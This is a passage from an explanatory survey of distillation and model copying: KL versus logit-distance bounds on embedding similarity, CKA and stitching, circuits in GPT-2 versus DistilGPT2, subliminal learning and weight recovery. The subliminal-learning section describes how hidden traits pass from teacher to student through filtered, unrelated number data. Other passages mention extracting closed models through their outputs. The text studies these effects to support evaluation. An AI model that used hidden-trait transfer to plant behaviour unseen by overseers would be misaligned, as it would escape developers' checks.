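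The condition is necessary. If every unembedding has the same third number, for example, then the third number in an embedding adds the same amount to every logit, and softmax cancels it. A copy could have any value in that position and still produce the same probabilities.

The proof is short. Choose a reference label y₀ and take the difference between two log-probabilities, so that the softmax denominator cancels:

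log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·( g(y) − g(y₀) )

If the copy's probabilities equal the teacher's, the left-hand side is the same for both models, so the right-hand side must be too. Diversity lets us pick m labels whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. With the teacher's differences as the columns of a matrix L and the copy's as the columns of L′, the m equations become

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x), and so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x)

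The matrix (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ depends only on the unembeddings, so the same matrix converts the copy's embedding into the teacher's for every input. (The other half of the diversity condition, on the embeddings, guarantees that this matrix is invertible.)

The two models can have different architectures and numbers of layers, as long as their embeddings have the same length. If a linear probe on the teacher's embedding (a weighted sum of its numbers) shows whether a statement is true, another linear probe does the same on the copy's embedding.

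All this assumes equal probabilities on every input, which a distilled copy almost never achieves. A guarantee that nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent embeddings would be far more useful.

### A small KL divergence is not enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions while their embeddings are far from linearly equivalent.

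They construct such a pair explicitly. All the teacher's unembeddings have the same length ρ, and each embedding is closer in direction to one label's unembedding than to any other. The copy has the same set of unembeddings but assigns them to different labels. Each of its embeddings moves with its label, keeping its length and its angle to that label's unembedding. As ρ grows with the embeddings fixed, both models become increasingly certain of the same label for each input, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero.

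A small version has four labels and two-dimensional embeddings. Every embedding has length 1 and points exactly along its own label's unembedding:

| Label | Direction in the teacher | Direction in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | 0° |
| dog | 90° | 180° |
| car | 180° | 90° |
| truck | 270° | 270° |

For a photograph of a cat, the teacher's logits are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog", −ρ for "car" and 0 for "truck". The copy's logits, in the same order, are ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. At ρ = 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence is 0.13 nats. At ρ = 12, both give it more than 99.99%, and the KL divergence is 0.00007 nats. The KL values are the same for photographs of the other three classes.

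No linear map turns the teacher's embeddings into the copy's. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but "cat" and "car" are opposite in the teacher and at right angles in the copy. This doesn't contradict the theorem about equal outputs, because the KL divergence never quite reaches zero.

A linear probe for "animal" can always be right on the teacher's embeddings, but no linear probe can always be right on the copy's, even though the two models classify every photograph identically. In the teacher, a straight line separates the two animals from the two vehicles. In the copy, the animals lie opposite each other with a vehicle on either side, so no straight line can separate the animals from the vehicles.

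### Mean canonical correlation

Nielsen and colleagues use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to measure how close two sets of embeddings are to linear equivalence. CCA finds one direction in the teacher's embeddings and one in the copy's such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has m pairs. The mean of the m correlations, called the mean CCA, equals 1 only if a linear map, possibly with a constant shift, turns one set of embeddings into the other.

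In the example with four labels, one diagonal direction separates "cat" and "truck" from "dog" and "car" in both models, which gives a correlation of 1. The remaining pair of directions has a correlation of 0. If the test set has the same number of photographs of each class, the mean CCA is 0.5 for every value of ρ.

In a simulation of the full construction, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) found an even greater mismatch:

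| Length of unembeddings ρ | KL in nats | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A copy with a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats from its teacher would pass almost any ordinary test of fidelity, but in this case its embeddings have practically no linear relation to the teacher's.

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this effect in networks trained normally. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10 so they could plot where each class ended up. "Truck" and "automobile" were always neighbours, but in one training run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean CCA of 0.55.

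They compare this to their construction, but the two models were not close in KL. The divergence was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, while a model that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% could have a divergence of at most 2.3. Neither model was trained on the other's outputs. The example therefore shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

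### The effect of improbable labels

KL gives so little assurance because it weights each label by the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives a label a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the copy gives it 10⁻¹². That label's term in the KL is

10⁻⁶ × log(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹²) = 10⁻⁶ × 13.8 = 0.000014 nats

The difference hardly affects the KL, but the log-probabilities are 13.8 apart. In the proof above, we calculated the embedding from differences between log-probabilities and gave each of the m equations equal weight. An error of 13.8 for an improbable label can therefore shift the embedding as much as the same error for a probable one.

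Most labels are improbable for most inputs. When an image could show a cat or a dog, a classifier assigns almost no probability to "spaceship" or "chair". Similarly, only a few tokens are plausible continuations of most sentences. The probabilities of the improbable labels contain a lot of information about the embedding, but they contribute very little to KL divergence.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore compare the logits instead. With u and u′ as the two models' centred logits (shifted so that they average zero for each input), the squared logit distance is

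d² = mean over inputs of Σ_y ( u_y(x) − u′_y(x) )²

Every label has the same weight, however improbable. The label with probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² would add about 190 to the sum for its input. Nielsen and colleagues sum the squared differences over the labels, whereas the root mean squared difference in the discussion of temperature averages them. For k labels, Nielsen and colleagues' distance is therefore √k times as large.

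An evaluator can compute this distance from log-probabilities, but needs all of them at high precision. An interface that rounds its scores or returns only the five most likely tokens loses the information that distinguishes logit distance from KL.

### Bounds between KL, logit distance and mean CCA

A small logit distance guarantees a small KL, because Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that

2 × KL ≤ d²

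In the other direction, there is no general bound. In the example with four labels, d² is 2ρ², so the logit distance grows without limit as the KL shrinks to zero. A bound does exist if neither model ever gives any label a probability below some floor τ (less than 1/3):

d² ≤ ( 4 (log τ)² / τ ) × KL

With a floor of 10⁻⁵ and a KL of 0.001 nats, (log τ)² is about 132.5, so the squared logit distance is at most

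4 × 132.5 / 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 ≈ 53,000

This guarantee is very weak. The floor alone keeps any two log-probabilities within 11.5 of each other, which limits the squared distance to about 132.5 per label, or 13,250 for a classifier with 100 labels. With fewer than 400 labels, a KL of 0.001 therefore guarantees nothing beyond this limit.

Language models have many more labels, but the floor is unrealistic for them. With 50,000 tokens, a floor of 10⁻⁵ would use up half of the probability at every step. A lower floor would make the bound even weaker.

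A better proof couldn't improve this bound much. If the teacher gives two labels the probabilities 2τ and 1 − 2τ, and the copy gives them τ and 1 − τ, the KL is at most 1.4τ, but the log-probabilities of the first label differ by 0.69. A bound on the logit distance is therefore useful only when the KL is about as small as the smallest probability. The symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness.

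Logit distance, by contrast, does limit how much the embeddings can differ:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ)

Here μ, the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the teacher's logits, measures how much those logits vary across inputs in the direction in which they vary least. Whether a logit distance is small or large therefore depends on the spread of the teacher's logits. In the four-label example, μ is ρ² and d² is 2ρ², so the bound is zero for every ρ and does not falsely guarantee that the representations are similar.

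A similar bound holds for linear probes. If a probe on the teacher's embeddings gives a concept's probabilities exactly, then some probe on the copy's embeddings gives probabilities whose KL from those is at most a constant times d². The constant depends on the probe's weights and the teacher's unembeddings.

Mean CCA compares only representations, so it can't replace a comparison of outputs. If a copy has the teacher's embeddings and the teacher's unembeddings multiplied by two, mean CCA is 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings. But the copy's logits are twice the teacher's, so it gives its top prediction a higher probability than the teacher does.

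### Distillation with KL and with logits

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested whether students trained on logits end up with embeddings more like their teacher's. They trained five teachers on each of three datasets, then distilled students from every teacher with three losses, using five random seeds for each loss. The losses were the KL divergence, the squared logit distance (L2), and the sum of absolute differences between logits (L1), which Truong and colleagues had used in their data-free attack.

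The first dataset, Synth, consists of points on spirals in a plane, in seven classes, and the models have two-dimensional embeddings. For CIFAR-100, the teachers were ResNet-50 networks and the students were smaller ResNet-18 networks, all with embeddings of 50 numbers. The third dataset, SUB, contains synthetic pictures of birds from 33 species, and the embeddings have ten numbers. On test data, the students scored:

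| Dataset | Loss | Label accuracy | KL in nats | Logit distance | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 77.0 | 0.580 |
| Synth | L1 | 99.9% | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| Synth | L2 | 99.9% | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | L1 | 49.2% | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 | 49.3% | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |
| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.645 | 373 | 0.417 |
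| SUB | L1 | 92.2% | 0.151 | 34.0 | 0.993 |
| SUB | L2 | 91.9% | 0.173 | 32.0 | 0.994 |

On each dataset, the three kinds of student are almost equally accurate, but the KL students' embeddings are much less like the teacher's.

The bird pictures also show what this means for a probe. Every SUB picture has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour or beak shape. The teachers learned both species and attributes, so a linear probe could read the attributes from their embeddings. The students learned from the teachers' outputs for species. Nielsen and colleagues then measured how accurately linear classifiers could recover the attributes from each model's embeddings:

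| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| KL student | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| L1 student | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| L2 student | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Guessing would give 3%, so the KL student lost almost all the attribute information in its teacher's embeddings, even though it named the species slightly more accurately than the teacher. Comparing only their species accuracies would not have revealed this loss.

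A student can learn about beaks from species outputs because 33 logits are more than enough to determine an embedding of ten numbers, up to a linear map. Two pictures of the same species with different beaks can produce different logits for the 32 other species, and a student that matches all the logits learns this difference. The difference has little effect on KL if those species are all improbable.

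Nielsen and colleagues also varied the students' embeddings from two to ten dimensions, using a single teacher. KL students reached the teacher's species accuracy with three dimensions, whereas L1 and L2 students needed at least six. Longer embeddings helped the L1 and L2 students recover the attributes but made almost no difference to the KL students. This suggests that the KL students made little use of the extra dimensions because they didn't need them to name the species.

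### How far the experiments support the theory

The theory concerns two copies with the same small KL but different embeddings, while the experiments mostly compare students with different KLs. On Synth and SUB, the L1 and L2 students had both better embeddings and a lower KL than the students trained to minimise KL. On SUB, for instance, the KL was 0.151 nats for the L1 student and 0.645 for the KL student. Ranking the students by KL alone would therefore have correctly identified the ones with better embeddings.

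The students' KL divergences were most nearly equal on CIFAR-100. The KL student had a slightly lower divergence than the other two but a much lower mean CCA, so ranking the students by KL would have given the wrong order for how similar their representations were to the teacher's. However, none of these students was close to its teacher in output, with divergences of about 1.3 nats.

Synth provides the best evidence that a trained student can have a small KL but different embeddings from its teacher. The KL student's divergence was only 0.046 nats, low compared with those in the distillation studies discussed earlier, but its mean CCA was 0.58. However, Synth is an artificial task with two-dimensional embeddings, and the students trained for 250 passes through the data while the teachers trained for 1,500. A direct test would train KL students longer, or stop logit students earlier, so that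 all had the same small KL, and then compare their embeddings.

The KL students also learned at temperature 1. At high temperatures, KL distillation approximates matching the logits, so students trained by Hinton's procedure at a temperature of 20 might resemble the L2 students more than these KL students do. The results favour logit losses over KL at temperature 1, but they do not show how much of that advantage would remain over KL at a well-chosen temperature.

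The comparison doesn't include a control network trained on species labels alone, without the teacher. Such a network might also have a mean CCA of about 0.4 with the teacher and an attribute accuracy of about 6%. If so, KL distillation would have passed on nothing of the embeddings beyond what networks learn from the task itself. This is less of a problem for the L1 and L2 results, because the KL students had the same architecture and training pictures and scored far worse.

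Nielsen and colleagues' error margins are too small, because the formula they use to combine results for different teachers ignores variation between those teachers. They also introduce a dissimilarity measure, which tests how well linear maps calculated from the unembeddings convert the copy's embeddings into the teacher's. They report two different values of it for the KL students on Synth, 49.5 and 6.07. Neither problem changes the overall result, since the gaps in mean CCA are large and the dissimilarity measure also favours the logit students on every dataset.

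Matching the logits has a drawback too. The logit distance gives full weight to improbable labels even when the teacher's values for them are mostly noise, so the student learns the noise. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the developer wants a good classifier or a faithful copy of the teacher's embeddings.

### Which models the theory covers

The guarantees apply only to the last representation before the output. Extending them to earlier layers would first require a theorem about what the outputs reveal about those layers, and Nielsen and colleagues (2025) describe this as an open problem.

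The theory also requires more labels than embedding dimensions, which many image classifiers don't have. A standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet has embeddings of 2,048 numbers but only 1,000 labels. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, Nielsen and colleagues met the requirement by reducing the embeddings to 50 numbers for 100 labels. Without enough labels, some directions in the embedding have no effect on the output, so even a copy with exactly the teacher's probabilities could differ from the teacher in those directions.

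Language models usually meet the requirement. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of roughly a thousand numbers. But neither paper includes experiments on language models. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) leave these for future work and say that the effect of a logit loss on training larger models needs systematic study. The two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo described earlier had nearly equal KL but very different rank correlations with their teacher. This is some evidence that the problem is real, although that comparison concerned only outputs.

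Distilled language models are also often smaller than their teachers, with shorter embeddings. No invertible matrix can then relate the two, so exact linear equivalence is impossible. A more general version of the bound implies that if the copy's embeddings have m′ numbers and the teacher's have m, the squared logit distance is at least the sum of the m − m′ smallest of the m eigenvalues that describe the spread of the teacher's logits. A smaller copy can therefore match the logits closely only if the teacher makes little use of some of its dimensions.

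### Why training often produces similar embeddings anyway

The theorem proves that models with a small KL and different embeddings exist, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them. There is considerable evidence that networks often learn similar representations without any pressure to. Roeder, Metz and Kingma, quoted by Nielsen and colleagues (2025), observed that representations tend towards linear equivalence as models and datasets grow.

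Nielsen and colleagues found a similar trend in a small experiment. They trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle from the horizontal axis, with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons and 20 random seeds for each width. They then compared the networks that were more than 90% accurate with one another. The wider networks had more similar embeddings and more similar outputs, as measured by a distance based on log-probabilities. A small enough distance also guarantees some similarity between the embeddings, but for two-dimensional embeddings it must be below 0.25. The two CIFAR-10 models with permuted classes were about 1.55 apart, which is above that limit.

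Ordinary classifier training in effect minimises the KL from the correct labels. Since a small KL guarantees little about the representations, something else must make them similar. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) suggest that the early phase of training may be a cause. They also cite a 2025 study by Li and others, which found that models' representations are more alike when their datasets and tasks overlap. A distilled student usually has the same task as its teacher and often the same inputs, so some similarity is likely whatever the loss. The results on SUB show that the representations can still be too different for a probe to work.

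The amount of similarity also depends on the measure. Nielsen and colleagues cite Huh and others (2024), who found only limited convergence when they compared models with standard linear measures, but stronger alignment when they checked whether the same inputs were nearest neighbours in both models. The two kinds of measure also differ in the four-label example, where each photograph's nearest neighbours belong to its own class in both models, although the mean CCA is only 0.5 and the probe for animals fails on the copy.

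## Hidden layers and mechanisms in distilled copies

The theorems about embeddings cover only the last representation before the output, but most of a network's calculation happens in earlier layers. Two networks can differ in those layers even if their outputs are identical on every input.

A two-layer linear network is the simplest example. It multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a matrix W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix A,

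W₂ W₁ x = (W₂ A⁻¹)(A W₁) x

so a network with the weights A W₁ and W₂ A⁻¹ computes the same function, but its hidden activations are A times those of the original.

Take networks with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. These three all compute 2x₁ + 3x₂:

| Network | Hidden activations h₁ and h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| P | x₁ and x₂ | 2h₁ + 3h₂ |
| Q | x₁ + x₂ and x₂ | 2h₁ + h₂ |
| R | 2x₁ + 3x₂ and 0 | h₁ |

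Q comes from P by the formula above. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), P's hidden vectors are at right angles, while Q's are 45° apart. R computes the answer in its hidden layer. A linear probe can recover x₁ from the hidden layer of P or Q, but no probe of any kind can recover it from R's, because inputs with different values of x₁, such as (3, 0) and (0, 2), produce the same hidden vector, (6, 0).

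### How freely a hidden layer can vary

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for every set of weights with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest possible training error. To compare hidden layers, they use the representational similarity matrix, a table of the dot products between the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs:

RSM = HᵀH

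where each column of H is the hidden vector for one input. They prove that this matrix can take almost any form without changing the network's outputs on the training data. In one example, they chose optimal weights for which the hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

The training data completely determine the matrix in two special cases. In the first, the network has the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In the second, it has the smallest possible sum of squared hidden activations on the training data plus squared output weights. If two networks are optimal in the same sense, their hidden vectors differ only by a rotation or reflection.

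Braun and colleagues then found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these special cases, because only networks of the second kind minimise the expected error under such noise. Requiring low error on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not have this effect. A copy's good test score is therefore no evidence that its hidden layer resembles the teacher's.

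They found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while the network kept its predicted label for every training image. Its labels for other images may have changed. But they could also rearrange the similarity matrix without changing any output, for example by duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies.

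These results show which weights are possible, but not which ones training produces. Gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, which Braun and colleagues suggest may be why trained networks tend to have similar hidden layers. An evaluator has to examine a real copy's hidden layers to find out how similar they are to the teacher's.

### Similarity indices

Klabunde and others, in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), distinguish functional measures, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare the activations of intermediate layers. They warn that each gives only a partial view.

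A common representational measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The evaluator runs the same inputs through both models, shifts each neuron's activations so that they average zero, and computes the two similarity matrices K and L. Then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √( ⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩ )

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation, a reflection or an overall change of scale. The layers can have different numbers of neurons, since both matrices have one row and one column per input.

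A high CKA shows that two layers arrange the tested inputs similarly, but not that the rest of each network uses that arrangement in the same way. A network with P's hidden layer and the output 5h₁ − h₂ has a CKA of 1 with P but computes a different function. Conversely, P, Q and R all compute the same function, but for the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the CKA is only 0.80 between P and Q and 0.71 between P and R.

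Researchers also use linear regression to test how well one model's activations predict another's. The direction matters here, because P's activations predict R's perfectly but R's can't predict P's. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which family of solutions the two networks came from, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

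### Model stitching

In model stitching, an evaluator runs an input through the early layers of one model, converts the activations with a small trained layer, and feeds the result into the later layers of the other. If the combined network works well, a simple conversion of the first model's activations is enough to give the second model's later layers the information they need.

Stitching can succeed even when the two hidden layers are very different. To stitch R's hidden layer to P's output, we only need to halve h₁. P's output is then 2 × (h₁/2) = h₁, which is the right answer, even though R has lost the separate values of x₁ and x₂. The conversion layer may also learn part of the task itself, so it should be simple. The evaluator should also repeat the test with an untrained network in place of the first model.

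### Causal interventions

The most direct method is to change part of a network while it runs and measure the effect on the output. In ablation, the evaluator replaces a component's activations with zeros or an average, which removes the component's input-specific contribution. In activation patching, the evaluator runs the network on two inputs and copies a component's activations from one run into the other. If this restores a correct answer, the answer depended on information in those activations.

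If matching components in the teacher and the copy respond alike to these tests, that is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a high CKA, but only for the components and inputs tested. Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if another component takes over its function, and unnatural activations can disrupt a network in ways that have little to do with the component's normal role.

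### Counting in GPT-2 and its student

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) used ablation and patching to compare the 12-layer GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, its publicly released 6-layer student. They looked for circuits, small sets of components that together carry out a task. In their main task, the model reads a text such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2. ..." and has to supply the next number.

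The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Haskins and Adams measured performance as the logit of the correct number minus the logit of the last number in the text. They kept every component whose removal lowered this difference by at least 20%. The resulting circuits were sufficient for most of the performance, since removing everything else lowered the difference by only 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. The teacher's logit difference was 6.12 when the whole network was running and −0.28 without the circuit. For the student, the two values were 3.75 and −0.31.

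Three of the teacher's attention heads had a clear counterpart in the student (layers are numbered from 0):

| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Loss when removed: teacher | Loss when removed: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Move them to the final token | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Find the successor | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

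The student depended much more on each head than the teacher did. Haskins and Adams attribute this to the student's smaller size, which leaves it fewer backups. They also found that one of the student's feedforward blocks resembled two of the teacher's, as if it had merged them. The student had no counterpart to a teacher head that detects repeated items, or to a block that pushed the teacher towards the wrong answer.

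A simpler explanation for the matches in the table is that DistilGPT2 inherited these heads from GPT-2 instead of learning them from its outputs. This is probably what happened, because DistilGPT2's developers used every other layer of GPT-2 as its starting weights. Each student head also has the same number as its counterpart in the teacher, although the order of heads within a layer doesn't affect the output. With 12 heads per layer, three such matches would happen by chance only once in 1,728 times. Someone who copies a model through its answers doesn't have its weights to start from.

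Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score for the internal match:

A = mean over matched components of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of the two components' activations, and I_T and I_S are their influences. A component's influence is the effect of removing it, divided by the largest such effect in its own model. The score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 was 0.95 on the counting task, but it was also 0.92 on a task DistilGPT2 can't do, identifying who receives something in a sentence. Because the influences are relative, the score doesn't measure whether the components succeed, so a high score doesn't establish that the student has the teacher's ability.

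### One ability kept and one lost

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) examined the same two models. CKA between layers at the same relative depth was 0.9998 for the earliest layers, 0.97 in the middle and 0.79 for the latest. Between layers with the same number, it fell to 0.31 at layer 5, the student's last. These results are consistent with the student going through the teacher's stages of processing in half as many layers.

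Faumi and Sumanathilaka then tested two abilities whose circuits researchers had already mapped in GPT-2. One is completing a range of years, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. GPT-2 gave valid endings a total probability of 0.855, and DistilGPT2 gave them 0.750. The attention patterns of head 1 in the student's layer 4 and head 1 in the teacher's layer 9 had an average correlation of 0.945. They conclude that the student moved the mechanism into its shallower stack of layers, but this is the same pair of heads as in the last row of the table, so inheritance is again more likely.

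The other ability, which Haskins and Adams' score missed, is completing a sentence with the right name. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the answer should be "Mary". GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. In GPT-2, the teacher, heads in layers 9 to 11 find the right name and copy it to the output. One student head had an attention pattern that correlated at 0.65 with that of one of these heads but didn't favour the right name, so similar attention patterns are not enough to show that two heads have a similar function.

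Part of the causal test was poorly targeted, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched the student heads that had the same layer and head numbers as the teacher's, although their CKA results show that the student's layers correspond to teacher layers about twice as deep. The student's answers still clearly show that it lost the ability, and none of its layers noticeably shifted its output towards the right name.

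They describe this failure as invisible to aggregate measures such as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. But the student's perplexity on a set of simple stories was 17.6, compared with the teacher's 11.5, a difference of 0.42 nats per token. DistilGPT2's outputs do not closely match its teacher's, and comparing the two models' labels on the sentences about Mary and John would have exposed the problem without examining their internals. The two studies show that a distilled model can lose a mechanism together with the behaviour it produces, but they provide much less evidence about a student that behaves exactly like its teacher and works differently inside.

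Neither study includes a six-layer model trained on the same text without the teacher, so neither can separate the effects of distillation from those of size. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) does compare distilled and non-distilled students. It finds that distilled students share more of the teacher's strongest interactions (groups of input words that jointly affect the output). Distillation seems to pass on some of how the teacher combines its inputs. But researchers usually calculate interactions from a model's outputs on partly masked text, so the finding is evidence about which words matter together and doesn't show which components process them.

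### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits unrelated to the task it learns, which Cloud and others reported in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" more often than it did before training.

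Cloud and others also demonstrated the effect in digit classifiers. The teacher has ten class logits and three extra outputs. The extra outputs aren't part of its training objective, but training changes them anyway because they depend on the same hidden layers. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the extra outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student classifies over 50% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

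Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain why the shared starting weights matter. Let J_z contain the derivatives of the class logits for a digit with respect to the shared weights, and J_h those of the extra outputs for a noise image. Let e be the derivative of the teacher's loss with respect to its class logits. A small training step changes the teacher's weights by −η J_zᵀe, and so changes its extra outputs by −η J_h J_zᵀe. When the student takes a step of size η′ to match them, its class logits for the digit change by

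Δz ≈ −η η′ M Mᵀ e, with M = J_z J_hᵀ

Matching the extra outputs therefore changes the student's loss on that digit by about −η η′ |Mᵀe|², which is never positive, so the student either improves on the digit or stays the same. If the two models started from different weights, the two factors would no longer be the same matrix M, and the loss could rise or fall.

This derivation covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. In the same kind of experiment, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that training pushed the student weakly toward the teacher's task throughout, and that this push contributed to the transfer. Stanton and colleagues had found no benefit from sharing only the starting weights, but their students learned from the class outputs, which teach the task from any starting point.

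For language models, a shared starting point greatly helps a trait pass from teacher to student, but it isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal, then counted how many students preferred that animal more strongly than every control did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the two models differed in starting weights and training data order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The largest gains between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

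Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities acquired the preference more consistently, in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities include those of the animal words themselves, which explains some of this transfer. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left these words out of the loss.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. In one setting, training raised this to 50.4% when the evaluation used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a Pythia model trained that way.

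It is less certain that useful knowledge can pass through unrelated data. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on benchmark questions, then distilled them into students using data from other tasks. A Gemma student's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 29.29% to 35.86%. Those percentages fit the 198-question version of the test, where the gain is 13 questions, so chance could account for much of it. On ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, a small Qwen student improved from 50.00% to 57.25%.

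An evaluator who tests a student only on the task it was distilled for will miss all of these changes. The evaluator can't tell from a perfect score on continuing number sequences whether the student is fond of wolves, or from agreement on three extra outputs whether a network can read digits. The risk is greatest when a developer distils a model into another version of itself. A rival who copies a closed model from its text usually starts from different weights, so hidden traits of this kind should transfer much more weakly.

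### Do capable models converge anyway?

The evidence so far has mostly concerned how a copy's internals can differ from its teacher's. In contrast, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different data and tasks, and with different architectures, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the reasoning, images, text and sounds are all partial observations of the same world, so models that become good enough at any of them should arrive at similar representations.

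Huh et al. measured how similar two models' representations are by checking whether the models place the same inputs close together. For each input, the evaluator finds the nearest neighbours in each model, perhaps the ten closest, and counts how many appear in both lists. Better-performing models shared more neighbours with each other. If that holds generally, a good copy of a capable teacher would probably have representations similar to the teacher's, even if its training never rewarded that similarity.

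Later work has narrowed the claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that performance and similarity are linked only under the nearest-neighbour measure. Such a measure can miss differences that make a linear probe fail, as in the example with four labels. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, arguing that the events behind the data aren't themselves a representation for models to converge on. Braun and colleagues' results suggest that a shared tendency towards small weights could make hidden layers alike without any general law of convergence.

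Convergence would also make similarity weaker evidence that one model is a copy of another, because independent models would be similar too. Haskins and Adams' study includes one such comparison. DistilBERT has a different teacher, BERT, and a different architecture, yet its alignment score with GPT-2 on the counting task was 0.77, only 0.18 lower than DistilGPT2's score of 0.95.

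## Measuring recovery of the weights

Independently trained networks can have similar representations, but their weights won't agree to eight decimal places by chance. A match that precise is therefore much stronger evidence that someone has recovered a teacher's internals than any similarity score. Measuring it requires both sets of weights, which researchers usually have because they mostly attack networks they trained themselves.

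### Lining up the neurons

An evaluator can't simply subtract one list of weights from the other, because a copy may have its neurons in a different order and at a different scale. Take a teacher with two hidden neurons and a copy of it:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first | 2 and −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Teacher, second | 1 and 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Copy, first | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | −4 |
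| Copy, second | 8.004 and −4 | 4 | 0.75 |

When the weights are compared position by position, the largest difference is 7.004, although the two networks compute almost the same function. The copy's second neuron matches the teacher's first, because their incoming weights are in nearly the same proportion. The evaluator divides that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 and multiplies its outgoing weight by 4. For the copy's first neuron, which matches the teacher's second, it multiplies the incoming weights and bias by 2 and divides the outgoing weight by 2. After these changes, only one number differs, 2.001 instead of 2, so the largest weight error is 0.001.

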